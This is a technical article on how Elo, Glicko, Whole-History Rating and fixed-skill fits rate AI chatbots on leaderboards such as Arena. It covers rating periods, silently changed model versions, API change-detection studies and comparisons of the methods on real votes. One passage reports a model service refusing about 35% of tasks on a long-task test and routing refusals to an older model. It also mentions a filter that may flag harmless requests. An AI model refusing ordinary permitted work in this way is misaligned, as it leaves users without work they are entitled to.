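*GLICKO-BOOST*, Glickman's description of his entry to a chess forecasting competition, uses a simpler rule. If a player's score for the month is more than 1.96 standard errors above the expected score, the system enlarges the player's deviation and repeats the update. In his worked example, a player with a rating of 2075 and a deviation of 120 scores 5.5 out of 6 against opponents rated between 2250 and 2300. The rule raises the deviation to 153, and the player finishes the month at 2330 instead of 2265. The rule applies only to unexpectedly good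 results. That suits young chess players, who improve quickly, but it would not help a leaderboard detect that an AI model had become worse.

### How long should a rating period be?

Glicko treats strengths as constant within a period, so a long period hides changes. A very short period contains few games, which makes it hard to tell a change in strength from luck. Glickman suggests an average of at least 5 to 10 games per player in each period. npm's *Glicko 2 javascript implementation* quotes him suggesting at least 10 to 15 for Glicko-2, which must also estimate how erratic the results are.

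AI leaderboards can easily meet these minimums. Gemini 4 Carbon had 4,273 votes in mid-November, enough to fill more than 400 periods of ten votes. Leaderboards face a greater risk of having too many votes in a period, because Glicko updates each rating only once per period, using expected scores based on the ratings at the start of that period.

Suppose a new model with a true strength of 1900 enters at 1500 and faces opponents whose strength is exactly 1500. It wins 90.9% of its votes. If it receives 10,000 votes in its first period, the formulas raise its rating to 1784, which is still 116 points too low, and give it a deviation of just 3.5. Because of this small deviation, another period of 10,000 votes recovers only 32 of the missing 116 points, unless the drift variance is large. Even a model that won every vote could gain no more than 347 points in the first period.

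Shorter periods avoid most of this error, since each update starts from a more accurate rating. The fixed-skill fit does not have this error, because it repeats its corrections until the ratings stop changing.

### Using the whole history

Glicko also ignores links between ratings. Coulom's *Whole-History Rating* gives the example of two players, A and B, who join at the same time and play many games, but only against each other. The results show how far apart they are, but not how they compare with other players. If A then does well against established opponents, A's rating rises. B's rating should rise too, as it would in a fixed-skill fit, but Glicko leaves it unchanged.

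Szczecinski and Tihon (2021), in *Simplified Kalman filter for online rating*, trace this to a simplification of the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity, such as an aircraft's position, from noisy measurements. A full version for ratings would store a variance for each player and a covariance for each pair. The covariance records whether the errors in their ratings tend to go together, as A's and B's do. Glicko stores only the variances. An even simpler version gives all players the same variance, which is reasonable in a sports league where everyone plays equally often. If that variance also stays constant, the steps are the same as Elo's.

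TrueSkill, which Microsoft developed for the video game Halo, approximates what is known about each player's strength by a normal distribution, as Glicko does. After each game, it uses the normal distribution with the correct mean and variance. It calculates win probabilities with a normal curve instead of the logistic one, and it can rate players from team games and from contests with many participants.

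All these systems use filtering, which estimates a player's current strength from the results so far. Smoothing also uses later results to revise estimates of past strength. Duffield and colleagues illustrate the difference with Argentina's 2022 football World Cup win. Argentina lost its opening match to Saudi Arabia, a low-ranked team, and its filtered rating fell sharply. Its smoothed rating, which also reflected its later wins, changed much less.

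Revising past ratings can also improve current ones, because Glicko's filtering is not exact. Exact filtering would already match exact smoothing at the most recent date, where there are no later results to add. When new results show that a former opponent was stronger than it seemed, they also change what an old win against that opponent is worth today. Glickman's competition entry partly accounts for this by running each month's update twice, the second time with the opponents' new ratings. In his example, one player drops from 2255 to 2051 in the first run but only to 2075 in the second, because the opponents also had better results than their old ratings implied.

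Coulom's Whole-History Rating (WHR) goes much further and re-estimates every player's rating on every day they played. Apart from a weak prior that prevents infinite ratings, it looks for the set of rating curves that maximizes

Σ log P(result) − Σ (R(t₂) − R(t₁))² / (2w² · (t₂ − t₁))

The first sum covers all games. The second covers each pair of consecutive days, t₁ and t₂, on which a player was active, and it penalizes changes in rating between them. Here w² is the drift variance per day. A small w penalizes changes heavily, so the curves are nearly flat, and as w approaches zero each curve becomes a single constant rating, as in the fixed-skill fit. With a large w, each day's rating depends almost entirely on that day's results.

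### What the extra modelling gains in games

Coulom compared the methods on games from KGS, an online server for the board game Go. He tuned each method on 726,648 games and then measured how often it correctly predicted the winner in 2,331,757 later games. The percentages of correct predictions are low because the server pairs players of similar strength.

| Method | Winners predicted | Best setting |
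|---|---|---|
| Elo | 55.12% | K = 20 |
| Glicko | 55.52% | drift variance of 20 per day |
| TrueSkill | 55.54% | drift after each game |
| Fixed-skill fit | 55.67% | no drift |
| Fixed-skill fit with fading weights | 55.70% | weights fall by 63% in 400 days |
| WHR | 55.79% | drift variance of 14 per day |

A difference of 0.09 percentage points is statistically significant at the 95% level. WHR predicted best, but the fixed-skill fit beat Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill, even though many players were beginners who improved greatly during the 2.5 years of the test. Coulom found this surprising and suggested that the many experienced players outweighed the beginners. The fixed-skill fit predicted 0.15 percentage points better than Glicko, and adding drift to the whole history gained another 0.12. In this test, using all the results together improved predictions at least as much as allowing strengths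 to change. The best drift for WHR was small, at about 71 rating points a year.

Fading weights are a practical compromise for a leaderboard because they need only a small change to a fixed-skill fit. However, Coulom points out that if a player stops playing, the weight of all their games falls exponentially, so the variance of their rating grows exponentially. With the best setting in the table, the variance multiplies by 2.7 every 400 days, whereas under a random walk it grows by the same amount each day. Fading weights can therefore make players' ratings jump when they return after a long break, while very active players may feel that their ratings are stuck.

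Duffield and colleagues tested the methods on professional tennis, football and chess, training them on three years of results and predicting the next year's. They scored the predictions by average log loss, where lower is better. In tennis, Elo and Glicko both scored 0.636, and an extended Kalman filter, a close relative of Glicko, scored 0.635. The filter beat Elo by more in the two sports that have draws, scoring 0.965 against Elo's 0.973 in English football and 0.972 against 1.001 in chess. For this comparison they used a version of Elo that gives draws their own probability.

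They conclude that model-based methods clearly outperform both Elo and Glicko, but they have less evidence about Glicko. Glicko counts a draw as half a win and doesn't give it a probability, so they could score it only on tennis, which has no draws. All but one of the other methods scored within 0.003 of Glicko there. Football, where 22% of matches are draws, is the closest of the three sports to Arena in its share of ties, and the gain from model-based methods there was under 1%.

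A leaderboard does not need to choose Glicko over WHR or the full Kalman filter to save computing time. WHR took about seven minutes to fit 10.8 million games among 213,426 players on a desktop processor from the 2000s, and Arena has fewer votes and only 427 models. For 427 models, the full Kalman filter would need only 427 variances and 90,951 covariances.

Faster computers don't solve the problem of modeling how strengths change. Coulom considers the model's use of one drift variance for both beginners and experts an important flaw, because beginners improve much faster. For computer programs, he recommends a rating system without drift. But his data include Crazy Stone, a Go program he wrote, whose rating rose considerably in 2007 while he was developing it. A random walk spreads such progress over every day of the year, but a program's strength changes when its developer installs a new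 version.

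## Is a new checkpoint the same player or a new one?

A chess player changes gradually, so last month's results are a good guide to this month's. A model with fixed weights does not change, so its chance of beating another fixed model stays constant as long as the voters and the kinds of prompt stay the same. But when its developer releases a new checkpoint, meaning a saved state of the weights, its strength can change suddenly.

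A new version's rating can jump up or down. On Arena's text leaderboard of early September 2026, IT之家 reported scores of 1505 for Claude Opus 4.6, 1502 for Opus 4.7 and 1493 for Opus 5, all at the high reasoning setting. Opus 5, the newest, scored lowest, by more than chance would explain. On the board for front-end web development, Opus 5 came third and neither of the older two reached the top ten. Glicko models changes in skill as a random walk, which fits jumps like these poorly.

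### What a name can hide

The simplest case for a leaderboard is a new version with a new name. In August 2024 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and Arena listed it as ChatGPT-4o (20240808). Tom's Guide's *OpenAI knocks Gemini off the top of chatbot leaderboard* reports that it scored 1314 overall and beat the May version of GPT-4o by more than 30 points on coding. The May version kept its own entry and votes.

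Developers also announce updates without changing a model's name, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in ChatGPT in 2025, according to the programmer Simon Willison. Claude Fable 5 is a more complicated example. Anthropic launched it in June 2026, withdrew it under a US government export-control directive and brought it back on 1 July (Schenck, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale*). It returned with a new classifier, a filter that may flag harmless requests by mistake (Montti, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*). On 12 July Arena recalculated the model's scores on the code, vision, documents and search leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards, in effect treating the relaunched model as a new player under the same name. Arena's notice did not mention the text leaderboard.

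Finally, a provider can change what it serves under a name and tell nobody.

Voters judge more than a model's weights. On the front-end board in September, Opus 5 scored 1688 at its maximum reasoning effort and 1661 at the high setting. Arena also has separate entries for models with web search, and for OpenAI models that run inside a coding tool ("codex-harness"). In September 2025, Arena gave separate names to copies of the image generator Seedream 4 that ran on the platform fal.ai, because of differences in hosting. But in August 2026, it moved two entries for the image model Cosmos3 from fal.ai to the developer's own service and kept their names.

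When Fable 5 refuses a request, the service sometimes passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis counted the older model's answers towards Fable 5's score, while Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included those answers and one that treated every refusal as a failure. Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, so the choice makes a real difference to its score. A person who votes on two anonymous answers cannot tell which model wrote them, so the votes rate the whole service that the leaderboard connects to, including its filters, settings and fallback model.

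### The two versions of GPT-4

Arena faced this problem in its first months. OpenAI released one version of GPT-4 in March 2023 (gpt-4-0314) and another in June (gpt-4-0613). On 27 June the GPT-4 service that Arena used switched automatically from the March version to the June version. Arena combined the votes on both versions under the name GPT-4.

The account comes from *Chatbot Arena*, a late 2023 blog post by LMSYS, the research group that then ran the leaderboard. LMSYS had been using Elo, which can follow a change in a model if it processes votes in order. But the ratings jumped around too much, so LMSYS calculated them for 1,000 random orderings of the votes instead. This steadied the ratings but also mixed votes from before and after 27 June, and GPT-4's rating became a blend of two models.

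When LMSYS moved to the fixed-skill fit, which assumes constant strength, it separated the versions. The March version scored 1201 and the June version 1152. A 49-point gap means that the older version should win 57% of votes against the newer one, and LMSYS was surprised. It offered three possible explanations:

- Arena's users had changed around July, in what they asked or how they voted.
- The March version had never faced the models that joined after July, which might make the comparison unfair.
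- People really did prefer the March version.

The first two explanations are possible because the two versions received their votes in different months. Distinguishing them from the third requires running both versions at the same time, with the same users and opponents. LMSYS put the March version back online and collected 1,000 new votes, including direct comparisons with the June version. It reported that the old version's win rates against other models stayed about as high as before. With a thousand votes, a rating has a standard error of 11 points, which is small enough to distinguish a 49-point gap from no gap but too large to measure the gap well.

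Much better data was available within months. Tom's Guide's *Claude takes the top spot in AI chatbot ranking* reproduces a leaderboard from late March 2024, with the March version at 1185 from 33,499 votes and the June version at 1158 from 51,860. The gap had shrunk to 27 points, little more than half the original margin. With that many votes, the gap's standard error is about 2.4 points, so sampling luck cannot explain voters' preference for the older version.

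It is not clear why the gap shrank. A fixed-skill fit averages old votes with new ones, so the newer votes presumably favoured the March version by less than 27 points. Part of the original 49-point gap may therefore have come from the voters, prompts or opponents of early 2023, as LMSYS had suspected, and part from chance.

Arena's voters ranked the June version below the March version, but it scored higher on MT-Bench, a fixed set of questions whose answers an AI judge marks out of 10. The June version scored 9.18 and the March version 8.96, according to the table in Hugging Face's *Upload leaderboard_table_20240716.csv* (2024).

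When GPT-3.5, OpenAI's cheaper model, went through a similar switch from a March to a June version, its rating barely changed, from 1106 to 1112. LMSYS then reported a "strange performance drop" for the November version, based on more than 5,000 votes. An operator who had seen only the first update might have concluded that pooling versions was safe.

### A 49-point drop handled in three ways

Suppose a model loses 49 points overnight, as GPT-4 appeared to. The leaderboard could keep the old entry and update it using either online Elo at K = 4 or Glicko with a rating deviation of 5 and no drift. Or it could start a new entry and fit it to the new votes alone. Like the earlier calculations, the table assumes opponents of equal and known strength, and no ties.

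| Votes since the drop | Elo: average error left (noise) | Glicko: average error left (stated deviation) | Fresh entry: standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49 (19) | 49 (5) | no rating yet |
| 120 | 24.5 (19) | 48 (4.9) | 32 |
| 480 | 3 (19) | 45 (4.8) | 16 |
| 4,800 | 0 (19) | 24.5 (3.5) | 5 |
| 48,000 | 0 (19) | 4.5 (1.5) | 1.6 |

Elo closes nearly all of the gap within 500 votes, but its permanent noise makes the drop hard to recognize. The difference between a model's ratings at two well-separated times includes the noise of both, about 26 points in total, so an unchanged model would appear to fall by 49 points or more about 3% of the time. On a leaderboard with 427 unchanged models, about 13 would appear to fall that far, alongside the one real drop.

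Glicko fails in the opposite way. A deviation of 5 carries about as much information as 4,800 votes, so without drift Glicko needs another 4,800 to close half the gap. Its 95% interval is then ±7 points around a rating that is still 24.5 points too high. The interval would not reach the true strength until about 116,000 votes after the drop. A fixed-skill fit that keeps both versions under one name has almost exactly the same error, so the error comes from pooling the versions, not from Glicko itself.

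The fresh entry starts with no information but has no bias from the old version. After 50 votes its standard error is down to 49 points, so it is about as accurate as the old rating. Elo is very slightly more accurate than the fresh entry for about the first 250 votes, and after that the fresh entry is more accurate than both alternatives.

Starting again does waste the old votes if the new version is nearly the same. Let N be the number of old votes, n the number of new ones and δ the true difference between the versions. Pooling biases the new version's rating by δ · N/(N + n) but reduces its variance from 347²/n to 347²/(N + n). Pooling gives the smaller total error if

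δ < 347 · √(1/N + 1/n)

The right-hand side is the standard error of the measured difference between the versions. With 4,800 old votes and 100 new ones it is 35 points, so pooling helps at first unless the update was large. With 4,800 of each it is 7 points. GPT-4's drop was above both thresholds, while the 6-point change in GPT-3.5 was below them. An operator doesn't know δ in advance, though, and a pooled rating gives readers no warning of the bias. (A compromise is to start the new version at the old rating with a much larger deviation, which links the two without treating them as identical.)

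### How often do models change without notice?

All of this requires the leaderboard's operators to know when a model has changed. LMSYS wrote in 2023 that most of its models were static because it had access to their weights, but that companies could change the models they hosted without notice. It tried to use fixed versions.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) have since measured how often such changes happen. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, they monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers for more than four months. An endpoint is the address at which a provider serves a particular model to other programs. Every hour they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and asked for one token, or word fragment, of output and the log probabilities the model assigned to its most likely first tokens.

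These numbers fluctuate slightly even when the model hasn't changed, because a request may run on different hardware or alongside different traffic. The researchers therefore compared the average over 24 samples with the average over the next 24, and flagged a change only if the difference was large in itself and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent mean. In tests on models they had altered themselves, the method could detect a single step of further training. Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year per endpoint at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

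They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. The rate varied widely between providers:

| Provider | Endpoints | Changes found | Changes per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 14 | 9 | 2.2 |
| Lambda | 18 | 6 | 1.9 |
| Nebius | 36 | 7 | 0.9 |
| Chutes | 71 | 11 | 0.8 |
| xAI | 14 | 1 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers found no changes to OpenAI's endpoints over a total of 6.9 endpoint-years, which is still compatible with each endpoint changing every two or three years. When they asked providers about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it made changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

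Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models with openly published weights. This complicates LMSYS's reasoning because, although published weights stay the same, a company that hosts them may compress them to save money or change the software that runs them. A leaderboard's operators can be sure that an open model stays the same only if they run the weights themselves.

Most providers do not reveal log probabilities. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that does not need them. At the lowest temperature, which removes deliberate randomness, a model normally gives the same first token every time. But for a few prompts, two tokens are almost exactly tied for most likely, and the output switches between them. A tiny change to the weights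 breaks the tie, and the model then always gives the same token. The monitor finds five such prompts, records the mix of outputs and then samples each prompt three times a day.

Over 23 days of monitoring, 8 of 53 endpoints changed and stayed changed. That is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, although eight events are too few for a precise rate. A public changelog confirmed one of the changes. On 29 January 2026, the provider Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model of twice the size. Customers could learn of the switch from the changelog, but a program that kept using the old name received answers from the new model.

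Neither study measured how much the changes affected human votes. The detectors respond to changes far too small for a voter to notice, and one of the 37 suspected changes was probably a superficial change to how the model's text is split into tokens. The rate of changes that matter to a leaderboard is therefore probably lower than these figures.

Some changes can affect a model's rating even when its weights stay the same. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them, and at the worst point they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. If the affected answers had won 30% of their votes instead of 50%, the model's overall win rate would have dropped by 3.2 percentage points, equivalent to 22 rating points.

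Votes alone would reveal such changes slowly. If the old rating is known precisely, an 80% chance of detecting a 49-point drop requires about 400 new votes, and the same chance of detecting a 10-point drop requires about 9,400. The monitors can detect a change within a day or two from a few dozen tokens, but they don't show whether the model got better or worse. A leaderboard's operators could use the monitors to date the change and the votes to measure its size.

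### How computer chess handles versions

Computer chess has had the same problem for much longer, and its rating lists treat each version of a program as a separate player. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023), a Swedish list, entered Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), which relies on a neural network, as version 0.29.0 with network 808544 of 12 January 2023, and named the file of opening moves it used. After 297 games, this combination was rated 3610, 39 points above the previous version tested. By the formula for votes, 297 games give an interval of ±39 points, though draws would narrow it. The compilers said they needed more games.

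*Computer Chess Index* (2026) likewise gives a version number and a date for each program, such as Stockfish 18.0 of 31 January 2026. Old versions can also be useful for comparison. When Stockfish adopted a neural network, *Chess.com Computer Ratings* (2020) kept the version without one on its list for this reason, under the name "Stockfish Classic".

Listing each version separately can confuse readers. On a computer chess forum, Sicilian101 (2024) complained that one of the CCRL lists, run by a group of engine testers, still had a Stockfish build from June 2023 in first place. Stockfish 16.1, from February 2024, was lower, and the new Stockfish 17 was lower still. Sicilian101 concluded that the site was becoming very unreliable. Someone replied that hundreds of games were still to be played on one of the lists. When each version starts with no game record, a better version can rank below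 its predecessor for weeks just because its rating is still imprecise.

Leela's network learns by playing against itself, and the project saves a long series of networks during training. *Leela Chess Zero Rating List (CCRL Estimate)*, by AlwaysHasIt, rates even these separately. It puts each network's self-play rating next to an estimate of how the network would score against other programs on a CCRL list, since self-play alone can miss changes in performance. One build of Stockfish in the list corresponds to 3985 on the self-play scale and 3605 on CCRL's. A network may learn to exploit its predecessor's weaknesses, which raises its self-play rating but helps little against other opponents. A developer who asks people to compare each checkpoint only with the previous one runs the same risk, and can reduce it by including some outside models in the comparisons.

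### The case for one continuous rating

People choose a service by its name, and they want to know how good it is now. A program that requested GPT-4 on 28 June 2023 may have received the June version without its owner changing anything. If so, the March version's rating of 1201 no longer described the model the program was using. A chess federation likewise publishes each player's current rating, not a separate one for each year of their career.

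Separate entries can serve this purpose too, if the service's name points to the version now in use. The drawback is that the current version has few votes just after an update. Suppose an update typically moves a model by 20 points. The old rating is then typically wrong by 20 points, and a new entry needs about 300 votes to be as accurate. A model that receives 10,000 votes a month collects those in a day. But a company that gets 100 votes a week on its own chatbot would have to wait three weeks, and it might have updated the model again by then. Such a company has good reason to carry the old rating over with a larger deviation.

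The argument for continuity also depends on rating the service people use. *Arena AI Model ELO History* points out that Arena tests models through developers' APIs (the interfaces for other programs), whereas consumer apps often add their own system prompts (standing instructions to the model) and safety filters. A continuous rating of the API can therefore miss a change to the app, however quickly the rating responds.

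The case for dynamic ratings is strongest when changes are unannounced, because nobody knows when to start a new entry. Suppose again that each change moves a model by about 20 points. At the rate of 0.86 changes a year, its strength would typically drift by 19 points a year. For a model with 10,000 votes a month, that is a drift of 0.05 points per vote, and Glicko would settle at a K of about 0.11 and a deviation of 4.3 points. After a sudden change, it would need 4,500 votes, or about two weeks, to correct half the error, while a system that assumes no drift might need years. But an operator who knew the date of the change could start a new entry and, in the same two weeks, have an unbiased rating with a standard error of 5 points.

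Daily monitoring can often supply that date. At the average prices of the endpoints in the 2026 study, hourly checks with the method that needs only output tokens would cost $0.52 a year per endpoint. However, the researchers found suitable prompts on only 78% of 131 endpoints, and the method fails if the provider hides the model's reasoning, because the first token is then hidden too. It would also flag some changes that make no difference to voters, needlessly splitting the model's votes. But at 0.86 alerts a year, a model with 10,000 votes a month would still collect about 140,000 votes between alerts.

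## How have Elo, Glicko and fixed-skill fits performed on real votes?

Arena launched in May 2023 with online Elo and replaced it later that year. The ratings jumped around, so LMSYS first tried to tune K to keep them stable while still letting new models rise quickly, but no single K does both well. It then calculated Elo from 1,000 random orderings of the votes before moving to the fixed-skill fit.

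### What shuffling does to the votes

In a single pass of online Elo, later votes count for more, and the latest has the weight λ = Kq/4. In a random ordering, every vote is equally likely to come last. Averaged over all orderings, each of a model's n votes therefore has the same weight:

(1 − (1 − λ)^n) / n

The remaining weight, (1 − λ)^n, stays on the model's starting rating. After 2,000 votes at K = 4, this weight is negligible, and the shuffled average gives all votes equal weight, as the fixed-skill fit does. After 100 votes, 56% of the weight is still on the starting rating.

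Online Elo is meant to give recent votes more weight, but shuffling removes the information about which votes are recent. Once LMSYS shuffled the votes, the leaderboard could no longer follow a model that changed. LMSYS later switched to the fixed-skill fit and reported that the two methods gave very similar average ratings and almost the same ranking.

The switch to a fixed-skill fit improved the confidence intervals. LMSYS had based them on the spread of ratings across the 1,000 orderings, and later concluded that they were too wide. That spread measures the noise of a single Elo pass, which at K = 4 is about 19 points for any model with more than several hundred votes. On the list LMSYS published when it switched, a fixed-skill fit would have a standard error of about 11 points for the model with the fewest votes (1,041) and about 2.7 points for the model with the most (15,974).

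LMSYS gave two reasons for treating chatbots differently from chess players. It had the full vote history in one place, so it did not need a method that players around the world could calculate separately. It also expected most models to stay the same.

The first reason has become stronger, since LMArena reports that its current code runs more than 30 times faster than the old version. The second holds only for models that don't change. In *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024) state that when true strengths exist, the fixed-skill fit approaches them and the online score does not. Among the projects they mention, Agent Arena uses the fixed-skill version to rank AI agents and their components. RedTeam Arena uses the online version to rank models, target phrases and human players together, which makes sense if the players improve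 with practice.

### How much does the order matter?

In *Elo Uncovered*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) measured how much Elo ratings depend on the order of votes, the problem LMSYS had met. They simulated 1,000 votes between two models, shuffled them up to 10,000 times and recalculated the ratings each time. When the better model won 60% of votes, a single ordering usually ranked the pair correctly. When it won 51% or 55%, the two ratings often crossed. The results settled once they averaged over at least 100 orderings, which they recommended as a minimum.

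The noise formula for Elo predicts this pattern. At K = 16, one of the values tested, the gap between two ratings has a standard deviation of 53 points. Ratings from a single ordering of the votes would then rank the weaker model higher about 9% of the time if the stronger model's win rate is 60%, 25% of the time if it is 55%, and 45% of the time if it is 51%.

They also simulated three models, A, B and C. A wins 75% of votes against B, B wins 51% against C, and A never meets C. All three start at 1400. The first row of the table gives the ratings that these win rates imply.

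| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implied by the win rates | 1530 | 1339 | 1332 |
| K = 16, one ordering | 1509 | 1379 | 1312 |
| K = 16, average of 100 orderings | 1526 | 1341 | 1333 |
| K = 1, average of 100 orderings | 1496 | 1343 | 1361 |

At K = 16, averaging over orderings brings all three ratings close to their implied values. At K = 1, the average wrongly puts C above B, with a standard error of only about half a point. C loses to B only slightly more often than it wins, so C's rating falls mainly because B's does, and at K = 1 the record ends before C's rating has fallen far enough. Averaging over orderings reduces noise, but it cannot correct ratings that have not yet moved far enough from their starting value, a problem that a fixed-skill fit does not have.

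Shuffling the votes also adds no evidence. A model with a 51% chance of winning each vote will lose the majority of 1,000 votes about a quarter of the time, and every reordering of those votes will then favour the weaker model.

Boubdir and colleagues found the same contrast in a small set of human judgements on 400 prompts. Two Flan models with a 64–36 split kept the same ranking at every setting, while two Dolly models at 51–49 needed 100 orderings of the votes and a fairly small K to rank consistently. The researchers assume that language models have constant abilities, so they count any effect of vote order as an error. If a model had changed halfway through the record, however, vote order should affect its rating.

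*am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the shuffled average with a fixed-skill fit, using 4,321 Arena votes cast by 42 people on 20 models in spring 2023. The mean squared prediction error was 0.1238 for Elo averaged over 1,000 orderings and 0.1234 for the fit, a difference well within the margin of error. This agrees with the calculation above, since both methods weight old and new votes equally.

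The two methods disagreed on a few models of similar strength, including Koala-13B and Vicuna-7B:

| | Koala-13B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Wins against stronger models | 46 of 253 (18%) | 46 of 194 (24%) |
| Wins against weaker models | 147 of 207 (71%) | 66 of 108 (61%) |
| Wins against each other | 10 | 9 |

Shuffled Elo ranked Koala above Vicuna, and the fixed-skill fit reversed that order. Liu and colleagues argue that Elo gave Koala too much credit for its many wins over weak opponents. Slow convergence could have the same effect, because ratings still too close to their starting value only partly account for opponents' strength. But the difference between the two models' ratings has a standard error of about 25 points, so these votes are not enough to show which model is better.

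Bad votes can also distort a ranking that is stable under reordering. Liu and colleagues altered the votes of up to nearly half the judges, for example by reversing every win. This harmed the rankings from shuffled Elo and the fixed-skill fit about equally. A version of the fit that also estimates each judge's reliability had about 30% as much inconsistency.

### Four methods on the same votes

*Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of ranking methods on Arena votes. It uses 244,978 Arena votes on 57 models, with 954 to 30,416 votes per model, and a controlled set of 2,858 votes on 11 models, with 501 to 529 votes per model. It tests Elo, Glicko, the fixed-skill fit and a Markov chain method, which ranks models by how often imaginary walkers end up on them if the walkers usually move from the loser of a vote to the winner.

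One of their measures is how often the final ranking kept the order of three models when A beat B in most of the votes between them and B likewise beat C. The other is an F1 score for predictions on the quarter of the votes they had held back.

| Method | Order kept, Arena | Order kept, controlled set | F1, Arena | F1, controlled set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-skill fit | 77.3% | 56.7% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
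| Elo | 68.2% | 52.5% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Glicko | 56.5% | 53.3% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Markov chain | 51.4% | 51.7% | 0.77 | 0.88 |

On Arena votes the fixed-skill fit is best by one measure and third by the other. Neither result is as informative as it looks.

The first measure favours the fixed-skill fit by design, because it checks rankings against the majorities in the full record, and both the record and the fit count old and new votes equally. Some of those majorities are also unreliable. If two evenly matched models were compared only ten times, the majority is close to random, and a good ranking should sometimes contradict it. On the controlled set the differences are small, as the percentages correspond to 68, 64, 63 and 62 groups out of 120.

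The F1 score needs more explanation. It normally measures how well a classifier finds the items in a category, by combining the share of its selections that are correct with the share of correct items that it selects. Daynauth and colleagues apply it to numbers of wins. If a method predicts E wins for a model and the model actually gets A, and the overlap is the smaller of the two numbers, then

F1 = 2 · min(E, A) / (E + A)

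Suppose a method predicts that a model will win 55 of 100 votes, but the model wins 45. The method picked the wrong winner, yet its score is 0.90, the same as Elo's average on Arena. If it predicts 5 wins for a weak model that gets 10, the score is only 0.67, although the error is half as large. The score therefore depends heavily on how well a method predicts the few wins of weak models, and is a poor measure of how often the method picks the right winner.

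Daynauth and colleagues attribute the low F1 of the fixed-skill fit to uneven win-loss records. They argue that the fit overestimates strong models such as GPT-4 Turbo, which had 12,288 wins and 3,979 losses. But a fixed-skill fit reproduces each model's number of wins in the votes it was fitted to. If the held-back votes were a random quarter of the record, the fit should predict GPT-4 Turbo's total wins in them almost exactly. The low score more likely comes from the treatment of ties, from averaging over opponents with few votes, or from held-back votes that differed from the rest.

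The last possibility depends on how they split the votes. They describe a 75%/25% split but do not say that the held-back votes were the most recent. If they split the votes at random, each method's training data included votes from the same days as its test votes. Online Elo could then gain nothing from following recent changes, and averaging over those changes would not make the fixed-skill fit's predictions less accurate.

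Daynauth and colleagues advise against Elo for ranking language models, mainly because it is unstable, although it had the best F1 on Arena. Elo's accuracy varied more with K than Glicko's did with its starting deviation, and the best K was below the 32 that earlier studies had often used. Elo rankings on the controlled set could still change after 1,000 orderings. When the researchers ran Elo twice at K = 25, with 10,000 orderings per run, two models finished more than 10 points apart both times, but a different one was ahead in each.

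That result is hard to explain if each run reported a plain average. At K = 25, a single ordering has about 47 points of noise, and averaging 10,000 orderings should reduce that to about half a point. A reversal of this size looks more like the difference between two single orderings. The experiment is good evidence that one pass of Elo is unreliable, but weaker evidence against averaging.

For large and uneven sets of votes, they recommend Glicko, because its rating deviation should prevent a model with few votes from being ranked too high. The effect would be very small in their own data, because a starting deviation of 350 carries only about as much weight as one vote, and even the least-tested Arena model had 954 votes. Glicko's published deviation does show readers which ratings are uncertain, but so do the intervals of a fixed-skill fit.

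Their Glicko also lacks the step that increases the deviation between rating periods. Without it, Glicko should approximate the fixed-skill fit if each period is short. The two rankings agreed almost perfectly on the controlled set, with a rank correlation of 0.99, but the correlation was only 0.81 on Arena votes. Long rating periods are one possible cause. The comparison is therefore weak evidence on whether allowing strengths to change helps or hurts.

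### Predicting the next vote

A better test goes through the votes in order and predicts each one from the current ratings before updating them. Tang and colleagues did this with 1,493,621 Arena votes on 129 models and with records from several games. The table shows the average log loss of the predictions. Giving each side a 50% chance every time would score 0.6931.

| Data | Results per contestant | Elo | Glicko | TrueSkill | Win rate of each pair |
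|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 23,157 | 0.6607 | 0.6602 | 0.6611 | 0.6619 |
| Chess | 125 | 0.6391 | 0.6349 | 0.6308 | not given |
| Go | 60 | 0.6443 | 0.6375 | 0.6321 | not given |
| Tennis | 53 | 0.6242 | 0.6232 | 0.6209 | 0.6820 |
| Scrabble | 201 | 0.6730 | 0.6766 | 0.6756 | 0.6894 |

The method in the last column doesn't use ratings. It predicts each result from the past meetings of the same two contestants, with a small correction for pairs that have rarely met. It works badly in tennis, where most pairs have few past meetings. On Arena, with about 180 votes per pair, it comes within 0.0017 of the best method. A version of Elo that gives each model several numbers to represent cycles scored 0.6611 on Arena and had no advantage over ordinary Elo.

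On Arena, Glicko's average loss was 0.0005 lower than Elo's. If a method misjudges the gap between two evenly matched models by x points, its average loss rises by about q²x²/8, where q = ln(10)/400. An extra loss of 0.0005 therefore corresponds to a typical error of 11 points in the gap. An error that size barely affects the forecast for a single vote, but it is larger than the gap between first and second place on Arena's November leaderboard.

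By the same formula, the noise of Elo with a constant K adds about Kq/8 to the loss, which is 0.003 at K = 4 and 0.023 at K = 32. The best method in the table improves on a coin toss by only 0.033, so a chess-style K of 32 would cancel roughly 70% of that gain.

Tang and colleagues avoided this drawback with a shrinking step like the one in their regret bound, but with two adjustable constants. Without these constants, K would have fallen to about 1.6 by the end of the record. They chose the constants, and the other methods' settings, by performance on the same votes they used to report results. This is reasonable for showing what each method can achieve, but it makes very small differences between methods less meaningful.

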